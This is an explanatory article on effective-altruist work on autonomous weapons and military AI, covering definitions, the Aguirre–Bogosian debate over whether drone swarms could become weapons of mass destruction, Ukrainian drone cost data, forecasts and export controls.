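# Effective-altruist work on governing autonomous weapons and military AI

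## Autonomous weapons, military AI and the effective-altruist interest in them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Military AI covers every military use of artificial intelligence, including planning transport, watching for missile launches, picking out targets in satellite images, and autonomous weapons. Over the past decade, some people in effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, have come to see these technologies as a possible cause of global catastrophe. They have campaigned for a treaty, paid for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, and studied how AI might cause a crisis between nuclear powers to escalate out of control. Others in the movement have replied that the danger is overstated and that campaigning against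 the weapons may do more harm than good.

### Definitions

The definition above follows Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the revised text covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them but need not approve each attack. The EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon*, a topic page on the movement's main discussion site, defines the term in almost the same words. The United Nations uses the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

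A weapon is classed as autonomous by how it functions, and it need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence. The Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026 that such a weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description, and that the person who switched it on may not know what it will hit, or when, or where. A remotely piloted drone whose operator makes every targeting decision is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. A landmine, which contains no computer, is a borderline case.

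Writers usually sort weapons by the position of the human in a "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only what a person has chosen or approved. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way in the field. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but the operator decides whether to strike or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles, works this way in its automatic mode, since a missile may arrive before a sailor could approve each burst. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises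 the attack. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's technical definition.

The Altius also shows why these labels are hard to apply. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an "operator on the loop", able to fly a whole mission under supervision, but its users have reportedly kept the operator in the loop. The same drone can therefore fit either label depending on its settings and orders, and an outsider who took one apart might not be able to tell which applied.

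The word "select" creates a second ambiguity. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, and its examples of a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a case that the directive does not settle. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a human selected those targets, and equally doubtful that the commander who approved the original strike would be accountable for a mistake.

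Those drones would probably form a swarm, a group of many drones that coordinate with one another, so they need at most one operator. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm, because the pilots do the coordinating. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a single operator might still approve each strike. Anduril describes its Lattice software as running teams of drones under one person's command. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group expects networked drones to deceive and overwhelm even advanced air defences.

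A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 with Google as a partner, trained neural networks to recognise and classify targets in surveillance data. The data company Palantir later took over the work. Such a system always nominally leaves a human in the loop, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce the human's decision to a formality.

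### Weapons against people, vehicles and other weapons

One definition thus covers both a ship's gun that fires at missiles and a small drone that hunts people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, thinks debates about autonomous weapons go wrong when people treat these as one thing. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020), he sets aside cyberweapons and AI that only assists human planning, and divides the rest by target: weapons that attack people, weapons that attack crewed vehicles and installations (which he calls force-on-force), and weapons that attack other autonomous weapons. He includes automated missile defences in the third group.

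He worries most about anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are built to attack people, and especially about the small drones that campaigners call "slaughterbots". His first reason is that a weapon designed to find people can as easily hit civilians as soldiers, whereas one designed to find tanks or bases will mostly hit legitimate military targets, and any damage it causes on a huge scale will fall on an army.

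Another concern is scale. With rifles, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, so mass killing requires an organisation whose members all go along with it. A large enough stock of cheap autonomous drones would remove that requirement. One person could then cause many deaths with very little support, which Aguirre considers the defining feature of a weapon of mass destruction.

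Aguirre's remaining reason is that governments and terrorists would be more likely to use such weapons than other weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons wreck the territory they strike and kill indiscriminately, which discourages their use. Drones that pick out individuals leave buildings standing and let an attacker choose whom to kill. Aguirre concedes that this selectivity has a benefit, since a responsible military could programme the drones never to attack children or the wounded. But an attacker could also select victims by ethnicity, language or uniform, or by matching faces to photographs from the internet, and tell himself that they deserved it. Whether anyone could carry out killing on this scale, and at what price, is a separate and heavily disputed question.

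He finds force-on-force weapons "relatively less intrinsically concerning". His view of weapons used against other weapons is mixed. He knows of nobody who wants to ban automatic defences on ships, but a really effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate. The US Department of Defense drew a similar line in its 2012 directive, which allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed vessels and bases against sudden or massed attack, but not to select humans as targets. The 2023 revision replaced that passage.

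Aguirre notes that the boundaries between his categories are not firm. An army can redirect small drones from one kind of target to another, and can use many of them together to attack something large. A non-lethal machine may need only different hardware to become lethal. If weapons against crewed vehicles work well, armies will replace the crews, and the fighting will then fall into his last category.

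His essay also contains a tension about which danger is greatest. Anti-personnel weapons are the class that troubles him most, but in discussing relations between states he calls the accidental triggering or escalation of war "probably most worrisome", a danger he expects from an arms race in autonomous weapons of all types. Two fast, unpredictable systems facing each other across a border could start a war even if neither was designed to attack people. A ban on slaughterbots, the measure his institute has promoted hardest, would therefore leave much of that danger in place.

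### Effective altruism and its tests

Effective altruism developed around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and donors who wanted evidence about which charities worked. Its members hold that a given sum or career can do far more good in some uses than in others, and that people should find out which. Much of the movement's money still goes to global health, but a large part of its intellectual effort has moved to global catastrophic risks, which could kill millions or billions of people or even cause human extinction. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI.

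Effective altruism started with malaria nets and came to fund diplomacy through reasoning about expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has one chance in a million of preventing a war that would kill a billion people. Its expected value is a thousand lives, so if it costs less than other ways of saving a thousand lives, this reasoning favours it even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The weakness of the reasoning is that it depends on probabilities nobody can measure. Aguirre cites estimates of the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades that range from about 0.5% to 20%, and estimating how much autonomous weapons add to that risk introduces further uncertainty.

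Effective altruists compare problems without a full calculation by asking about importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much harm a problem does or threatens. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it. Neglectedness is how little money and attention it already gets. Effective altruists favor neglected problems on the theory that the first people to work on a problem find the easiest gains.

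Aguirre judged in 2020 that autonomous weapons passed all of these tests. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, agreed that the problem was important and neglected. The summary of its 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* points out that the largest campaigning organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm, which leaves few people, with little funding, to study how faster decisions, automation bias and early-warning software might bring on a war between great powers. The report disagrees with the campaigners about tractability, rating a formal ban as not the most tractable solution. It advises donors to concentrate on the states most likely to build the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two of them.

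### Who works on it

The Future of Life Institute is the best-known advocate of a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which it has called for alongside other organisations. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about swarms of tiny drones that use face recognition to find and kill people. The institute shares many concerns with effective altruism, but Aguirre wrote his essay because he had a "strong impression" that parts of the movement doubted the issue mattered.

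Founders Pledge is the clearest example of a funder within the movement that treats military AI as a priority in its own right. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which pools donations and makes grants to address the largest threats, has supported US–China dialogues on AI. In Founders Pledge's 2026 essay *What happens when war gets automated?*, research director Matt Lerner says the grants pay for conference rooms and professors' time away from teaching.

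Academic researchers of catastrophic risk have also studied the subject. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), by Matthijs Maas, Di Cooke and colleagues, examines both autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on nuclear command. The principal sceptic is Kyle Bogosian, who posts on the EA Forum as kbog. He disputed the case against autonomous weapons in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) and, at greater length, in *On AI Weapons* (2019).

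Beyond these, the commitment is patchy. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, provided the founding grant for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Analysts there study military AI, but the centre covers technology and security policy generally, and Coefficient Giving's own AI programme focuses on the risks of advanced AI systems rather than on weapons. The movement has also written little about autonomous weapons. The EA Forum topic page lists seven posts, including two by Bogosian, a notice of an American government commission's report, and a general review of organisations. The long study by Maas and colleagues drew no comments there. A forum tag is a crude measure of interest, since people also discuss these weapons under nuclear war or AI policy, but the small number of posts is more consistent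 with Aguirre's impression than with autonomous weapons being a major cause.

### What militaries have fielded

Autonomy in small weapons has advanced most visibly in Ukraine, though most of it falls short of the definition of an autonomous weapon. Radio links fail in combat, so designers give drones software to finish an attack after losing contact. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, an explosive drone that circles until there is a target to strike, could pursue a chosen target after losing connection, but operators piloted most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course without a signal, rank targets by computer vision and detonate by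 themselves. Because humans selected the target groups, this was closer to a semi-autonomous attack.

Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. That would make it a fully autonomous weapon, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and even if the drone can do this, it may not have done so. Lerner mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto Russian soldiers' faces and then fires.

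The older claim concerns Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in the country's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that pro-government forces used against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Because the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, some analysts concluded that they had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that description and says a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes from start to finish.

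| System or event | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Phalanx and similar missile defences | Autonomous in automatic mode, under supervision; the targets are machines |
| Harpy | Built to find and attack radars by itself; arguably autonomous |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Operators chose the target groups; software completed the attacks |
| V2U, from 2025 | Ukrainian intelligence claims full autonomy |
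| Kargu-2 in Libya | Some analysts infer autonomy; the manufacturer denies it |
| Face-locking drone in Ukraine | Early reports only |

Public evidence clearly establishes that weapons have attacked missiles and radars autonomously. Autonomous attacks on people have only been claimed, though some of the claims are plausible. A News points out that published information often does not show how far a human took part in a strike. A video of a drone hitting a soldier looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose him. Lerner's statement that slaughterbots are "a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields" therefore goes beyond the evidence if the word means drones that choose their own victims. He also reports that a public forecasting question on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025 closed with the answer "no". One sceptic, replying to Aguirre in 2020, took the absence of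 any publicly known programme to build such drones as a sign that they were neither easy to build nor very useful, but the V2U has since made that argument much weaker.

In Gaza the important systems have been decision-support systems. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel to produce targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. The Belfer Center study group presents them as tools for high-precision targeting and as evidence that AI can help commanders interpret information faster. Founders Pledge's essay describes them as a "mass assassination factory" that let Israel find and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. The two accounts are compatible, because a system can locate a person precisely but misidentify him, and the faster it supplies names, the less time an officer has to check each one. Under either account, Lavender and Gospel are not autonomous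 weapons, because they only recommend targets.

Much less is public about the American operations against Iran in 2026. Just Security cites the war as showing that AI now automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon is aimed, but names no system or strike. Lerner suggests that reliance on AI "may" already have led to dangerously fast decisions in the war. This is still conjecture, so it is weak evidence in an argument about escalation.

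The American build-up is better documented. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly delivered hundreds by then, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to ExecutiveGov's *SOUTHCOM Orders Creation of Autonomous Warfare Command*, the president's budget request for 2027 includes more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, $55 billion of it for that group. For comparison, the Belfer Center study group quotes an estimate that all the world's militaries together spent $9.2 billion on AI in 2023 and would spend $38.8 billion in 2028. The figures are not directly comparable, since the American request pays for airframes and explosives as well as software, but they give a rough idea of how much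 spending has grown.

The request also undercuts one of Aguirre's premises. In 2020 he thought the issue was tractable partly because there was "as yet relatively little strong corporate interest" in the weapons. A sceptic in the comments correctly predicted that agreement on AI weapons, which might look relatively easy for the moment, would become harder as the weapons proved useful in battle.

Two American organisations with nearly the same name have caused some confusion. On 21 April 2026 US Southern Command, which is responsible for American forces in Central and South America and the Caribbean, announced its own unit. The Department of War's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* gives the official name as the Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command. The unit will operate autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled systems, and its announced tasks include disrupting drug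 cartels and helping after natural disasters. Military Times' *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no date for the unit to become operational. Lerner calls it "the U.S. military's new Autonomous Warfare Command" and takes it as a sign that slaughterbots have become permanent. Lerner reads too much into a regional unit, many of whose machines will not be autonomous weapons.

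The national body came later, on 30 September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed services and will have powers like those of a service. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for a first working capability.

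AutoWarCom does not yet exist as a fighting command, and lawyers and reporters disagree about what creating it requires. Vincent writes that a new command of this type requires statutory authorisation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within sixty days, though the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget powers might need legislation.

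In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) stresses that US policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, though officials and commentators often assume it does. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. Just Security found no reports that the US has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not.

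## Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre's claim that small drones could become weapons of mass destruction is the most concrete of the catastrophe arguments because it includes prices and quantities that readers can check against later events. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* bases the claim on four premises: a weapon of mass destruction lets one person cause many deaths with little support, small anti-personnel drones fit that definition, they could be cheap, and people would be more likely to use them than nuclear weapons.

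The first premise is a definition, which Aguirre defends against two stricter ones. He argues that a weapon of mass destruction need not wreck its surroundings, since chemical and biological weapons harm little except living things. Nor must it kill indiscriminately, since a germ that attacked only people with certain genes would surely still count. These are fair points, but the definition puts no number on "many". Timothy McVeigh and one main accomplice killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a truck full of fertiliser, yet truck bombs did not become a field of catastrophic-risk research. Whether drone swarms belong with nuclear weapons therefore depends on how many people they could kill and how much that would cost.

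### The $400 calculation

Aguirre describes a slaughterbot as a microdrone, a bullet and the components of a smartphone, and thinks a factory could "plausibly" make them for $100 each. He assumes that half the drones succeed, so each death takes two drones, or $200, and that delivery doubles the cost to $400. Killing 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million, split evenly between manufacturing and delivery.

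Aguirre compares the drones with a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon exploding over downtown San Francisco, which by one estimate would kill 200,000 people and injure 400,000. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to make, after billions spent on development. At $100 million per warhead, each death would cost $500, so the drones would cost about as much to manufacture per death and far less to develop. Aguirre expects the gap to widen because new technology improves drones much more than nuclear warheads. He guesses that a major military could build such a drone weapon within a handful of years through a fairly minor programme.

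He also suggests that enough drones to kill 100,000 people could fit in one 40-foot shipping container. The container holds about 67 cubic metres. At two drones per kill, each of the 200,000 drones would have a third of a litre of space, roughly the volume of a drinks can, with no room for launching racks. The claim can be true only of very small drones, which have a short range.

### Range, warning and shelter

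Bogosian, replying to the essay on the EA Forum, first objected that the drones' range would be limited. By his figures, a $100 microdrone flies about 100 metres, while consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. An attacker could design drones to fly farther, but a slaughterbot must also carry the weight of an explosive charge and a computer.

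Manhattan has about 28,000 residents per square kilometre, so about 900 would be within 100 metres of the container and about 88,000 within one kilometre. A swarm with a one-kilometre range could therefore kill everyone within reach and still fall short of 100,000 deaths. If only a tenth of the residents were outdoors, the drones would need a range of about 3.4 kilometres to reach 100,000 people outdoors. At $500 a drone, the same formula gives $2,000 a death and $200 million for 100,000 deaths. That is still cheap for a government, but it is five times Aguirre's figure.

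Bogosian next pointed out that drones flying at 20 kilometres an hour need half an hour to spread over a radius of ten kilometres. If they attack as they go, the explosions alert people, who can warn others by phone. If they wait until they are all in position, people notice them overhead. Using several launch sites would shorten the flights but make the attack harder to time, especially if the defenders jam the drones' communications. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment, and could stay there for the few minutes before the batteries ran out. Larger drones could break through walls and windows, but would make the operation more expensive and complicated. People who expected attacks could put light roofs over pavements, or carry helmets, umbrellas or cricket bats, and fixtures in crowded places could fire at drones or launch defensive ones.

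Aguirre called this analysis "highly speculative". He thought it assumed that attackers would improve slowly while defenders protected every soft target in the country, and that even under these optimistic assumptions, the countermeasures and the fear would be a heavy burden. Bogosian replied that anyone who assumes attackers will improve should assume the same of defenders.

The southern Ukrainian city of Kherson has since provided a partial test. Russian pilots across the river have used small drones to hunt civilians there. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry called the attacks crimes against humanity and put the deaths at almost 150 over most of a year. Residents stayed indoors and the authorities hung nets over streets, much as Bogosian had predicted for a population under bombardment. The death toll is hundreds of times smaller than 100,000, but Aguirre was right about the fear,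 since the attacks made ordinary life impossible in parts of the city. Kherson does not prove either man right about swarms, because a human flew each drone and the attacks never came all at once on an unsuspecting population.

Operation Spiderweb is better evidence on whether a drone attack can achieve surprise. Ukraine's security service smuggled quadcopters into Russia and launched them from trucks near several airfields on the same day. OSW, a Warsaw institute that studies Russia and its neighbours, concluded that Russian security agencies had failed to detect the preparations. The attack weakens the objection that several launch sites would be too hard to coordinate. But the operation took an experienced intelligence service about a year and a half, by Kyiv's account, and used just over a hundred drones.

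### Who could obtain a swarm

Bogosian thought no terrorist group could order hundreds of thousands of purpose-built killing machines, because making them would be a large industrial job. He also thought it unrealistic that a military would build such drones and then lose them to terrorists. He had argued in 2019 that military targeting software tends to be tied to military electronics, and that insurgents in Syria, for instance, were not running pirated copies of American command systems. He accepted that drone terrorism was a real risk, but thought a terrorist would probably adapt civilian technology, which a ban on military weapons would not cover.

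In response, Aguirre largely dropped the lone-terrorist scenario. For attacks with more than a thousand casualties, he wrote, "the far greater risk is smaller state actors producing or buying them". He pointed to Chinese and Turkish drone exports to conflict-ridden regions, and to weapons leaking from states to armed groups, as from Syria to Hezbollah. This threat is more plausible, but it does not fit his original definition well. A small state that buys 200,000 drones already has an army, a treasury and people who follow orders, so the drones have not removed the need for an organisation. They may have made that organisation much smaller, and they would replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

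The same dispute had already taken place over the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. An executive in the film shows off a palm-sized drone that kills with a small shaped charge, and boasts that a $25 million order buys enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then murder politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, criticised the film that December in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that its story depended on four assumptions: governments mass-produce lethal microdrones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments cannot keep the weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful.

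Aguirre, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues answered him in the same magazine a month later. Bogosian later complained that nobody was publicly building such drones. Aguirre replied that the film was meant as a speculative warning, and that nobody criticized *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for depicting a war that had not happened.

Scharre objected specifically to the scenario of terrorists with microdrones. In his doctoral dissertation, which Aguirre's essay cites, he concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability, and he recommended regulation.

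The sceptics' doubts about production have held up poorly, because the war in Ukraine has made small attack drones a mass product. Dnes.bg's *До 15 дрона срещу един войник* (2026) reports that both sides build disposable drones by the million. An order for 200,000 would be routine for either army, though large for a terrorist group. But these drones are bigger than the ones in the film, and human pilots still fly most of them.

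### What a casualty costs in Ukraine

Founders Pledge wrote in 2026 that Ukraine's drones were "almost there", meaning close to Aguirre's $400, because they could "evidently" kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. It cited no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. He told The Economist in March that each kill cost $878 in matériel (Mazurenko, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*, 2026). In June he told Reuters that the average over the past year was about $918 (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian*, 2026).

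These are probably not prices per death. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's drone strategy leaves Russia losing more troops than it can replace* gives the force's own estimate as about $882 per confirmed strike on personnel, and a strike may wound rather than kill. Ukrainian officials are often imprecise about this difference. The commander-in-chief said that drones had killed nearly 28,000 Russians in June 2026, while the defence minister said that nearly 28,000 had been killed or seriously wounded.

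The defence ministry's Mission Control software records what each strike used up and what it hit. *For every $1 spent by Defense Forces to inflict damage*, a report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, gives the ministry's cost for June 2026 as $3,032 for each enemy soldier "eliminated", more than three times Brovdi's figure. *$3032 за руски войник срещу $1487 за инфраструктура*, on Dnes.bg, explains that this covers soldiers killed or wounded. Maksym Golubok, chief of staff of Ukraine's Charter Brigade, put the average higher, at up to $5,000 for each infantryman killed, according to the technology site dev.ua. He wants to bring it down to $100.

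| Estimate | Cost | What it counts | Same rate for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, 2020 | $400 | A death, with future mass-produced autonomous drones | $40 million |
| Brovdi, March 2026 (Mazurenko) | $878 | Matériel per soldier "wiped out" | $88 million |
| Unmanned Systems Forces (UNITED24 Media) | $882 | A confirmed strike on personnel | $88 million |
| Defence ministry, June 2026 (Dnes.bg) | $3,032 | A soldier killed or wounded | $303 million |
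| Charter Brigade (dev.ua) | up to $5,000 | An infantryman killed | up to $500 million |

Real costs in Ukraine are therefore between two and twelve times Aguirre's estimate, which is fairly close for a figure he worked out from component prices in 2020. The comparison is rough, though. Unprepared civilians would be easier to hit than soldiers at the front, who disperse, dig in and jam the drones, so attacking them could cost less. But Brovdi's figure understates the full cost because it covers only matériel, not the pilots' pay and training.

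The drone cost of killing a soldier has fallen, but nobody can say how steeply. Dnes.bg reports that in 2024 Ukrainian forces spent about $20,000 on drones for each Russian they killed. The newsletter article *Scaling to autonomous war drones* gives about $1,650 for the same year and extends the trend to between $270 and $400 by 2030. The article calls this an aggressive scenario because the Russians will respond with jamming, netting and dispersal. The two estimates for 2024 also differ by a factor of twelve, so the trend cannot support much of a forecast.

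The assumption that half the drones succeed should also be treated with caution. Kramarenko's *Syrsky summarised the results of the strikes against the enemy in June* reports over 437,000 drone missions that month and more than 200,000 verified targets struck, or about 46%. This is close to half, but the missions may include flights that were never meant to hit anything, and most of the targets were not people. Dividing the missions by the 28,000 casualties instead gives nearly sixteen missions for each soldier killed or badly wounded. Taras Berezovets, an official of Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces, told a drone conference that Russia will now use up to fifteen drones on a single soldier. He puts the price of a cheap drone at $500, so fifteen would cost $7,500.

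The premise about support is the weakest. Brovdi's force makes up 2.5% of the Ukrainian military, and it verified strikes on 90,470 soldiers in eleven months. If the military has about 900,000 members, the force has some 22,000, which works out to about four strikes per member. This is a remarkable rate for infantry-scale spending, but casualties still rise roughly in proportion to the number of people doing the work. Aguirre's argument requires autonomy to end that dependence on personnel, which it had not done in Ukraine. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, an EA Forum post, reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, judged that Ukraine was pursuing fully autonomous forces but did not yet have them.

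### Swarms and jamming

The largest displays of coordinated drone flight are weak evidence of how armed swarms would perform in combat. In Chinese light shows, a single computer has controlled more than 10,000 drones at once, but each drone follows a preprogrammed route, and no one is jamming or shooting at them. In a 2016 American test, three fighter jets released 103 unarmed Perdix microdrones, which flew in formation and adjusted to one another without a leader.

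The groups of drones that coordinate with each other in combat have been small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer typically sent about three drones together and had used up to eight. Russia's biggest night attacks involve far more aircraft. According to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Russia launched 7,503 long-range drones in May 2026, including four waves of more than 500. Most of these drones fly to fixed coordinates and don't need to communicate with each other, though journalists often call them swarms.

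*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a Shahed, Russia's main long-range drone, costs about $35,000 and hits its target less than 10% of the time. If a swarm of $100 slaughterbots did no better, Aguirre's $400 figure would rise to $2,000. The swarm might do better, though, because Ukrainian crews can watch a large, slow Shahed for hours, and they would not have that time against a small drone launched from two streets away.

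Drone designers have found two ways around jamming, which drowns out the radio signal between pilot and drone and was expected to be a cheap defence against small drones. Some drones use software to finish the attack alone, and others receive commands through a hair-thin glass fibre that they unreel behind them. Fibre-optic drones are immune to radio jamming, but each needs a pilot and a cable that can snag or break, so a single attacker cannot use them in thousands. They have probably slowed the move to autonomy by giving armies another way to keep control. Anyone defending a city still has a problem, because jammers work best against ordinary radio-controlled drones and badly against the autonomous ones Aguirre worries about.

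### Who has used drones, and for what

Aguirre's last premise is that people would use these weapons more readily than nuclear ones, partly because an attacker who can choose his victims would have fewer moral qualms. Aguirre added in the comments that the weapons would be harder to trace and would put their users at less risk. Bogosian replied that states go to war over national interests and that history does not show them becoming much more willing to fight when weapons become more precise. He also thought it contradictory to call the same weapons safe for their users and dangerously likely to escalate a conflict.

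Armies have used drones more readily than nuclear weapons. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* reports the defence ministry's count up to late October 2026, and drones caused about 70% of the Russian losses that Ukraine's general staff recorded for September. But these were tens of thousands of separate attacks on soldiers, similar to how armies use artillery, and heavy use in ordinary war is weak evidence of whether anyone would use drones for a massacre.

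The war also casts doubt on Aguirre's supporting claim that autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be far more effective than other kinds for seizing territory, since they would leave it undamaged. In Ukraine, cheap drones have so far made land harder to take by creating a "kill zone" up to 20 kilometres deep, in which tanks rarely move and infantry struggle to advance.

Armed groups have used drones for years, mostly in small numbers. Islamic State dropped grenades from them in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In January 2018 attackers sent thirteen drones at Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it stopped them all. The most worrying case is the October 2023 attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. Drones carrying explosives killed at least 89 people, according to the Syrian health ministry. Nobody claimed responsibility, which makes it an example of the kind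 of unclaimed drone attack Bogosian had asked about in 2020. It took place during a civil war, and no evidence suggests that the drones chose their own targets. Still, it shows that a few explosive drones over an open-air crowd can kill as many people as a large truck bomb.

### Forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, has hosted two questions close to this one. One of them, *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, drew 124 forecasters and stood at 38% when it closed. Founders Pledge notes that it resolved "no" in January 2025. This is weak evidence that the forecasters exaggerated the danger, since an event with a 38% chance usually doesn't happen. Bogosian had argued in 2019 that such murders were likely to be rare, because an assassin who can fly a drone himself gains little from letting it choose the target.

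The other question is Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* The forecast was 68% in late 2024, with 53 forecasters, and Metaculus showed 80% in October 2025. Founders Pledge reported 75% in mid-2026, the latest published value, but paraphrased the question as "more than 50 people" before 2035.

The 75% estimate comes from a small group of volunteers who may have chosen the question because the subject worries them. It is also hard to reconcile with another Metaculus forecast from October 2025, in which seventeen forecasters gave April 2031 as their median date for a G20 country to field fully autonomous lethal weapons, with a range that ran to June 2036. It would be odd if mass murderers were so likely to have such weapons by 2035 when the world's leading militaries might still lack them. Both forecasts could be right if killers use improvised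 autonomous drones, or if "slaughterbots" covers machines that a G20 army would not call fully autonomous.

Even a "yes" would be little evidence that drone swarms can be weapons of mass destruction, because fifty deaths is fewer than at Homs and a two-thousandth of the 100,000 in Aguirre's example. Given what pilots already do, an attack that kills dozens or hundreds looks quite likely within a decade or so. An attack that kills 100,000 would need a state's money, a swarm several orders of magnitude larger than any yet used in combat, and a city whose residents neither noticed nor took shelter.

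### Export controls, tracking and defence

Aguirre thought that anything less than an international agreement was "unlikely" to reduce the danger significantly. He wanted several measures, each of which would stop a different attacker: first a ban on slaughterbots, then agreements on proliferation, tracking and attribution for weapons that stayed legal, and investment in defences.

Export controls would work best against small states that buy ready-made swarms. Building 200,000 reliable drones with working target recognition takes engineers and a supply chain, and if the few countries that have both refused to sell, many governments could not get such swarms. Existing rules do not prevent these sales. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states, is strictest about aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but a slaughterbot would carry a few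 grams for a few kilometres. A new rule could cover finished weapons, miniature warheads and military targeting software, regardless of the weapon's range.

Controls on components would be less effective. Aguirre describes the parts as those of a hobby drone and a phone, which are made by the billion, and a government that seriously restricted them would cripple a civilian industry. Russia has built its drones despite heavy sanctions. For a terrorist, the explosive is probably the hardest part to obtain, and most countries already control explosives. Component controls would not prevent another attack like the one in Homs, but they might limit an attacker who wanted thousands of drones to dozens, which would save a great many lives.

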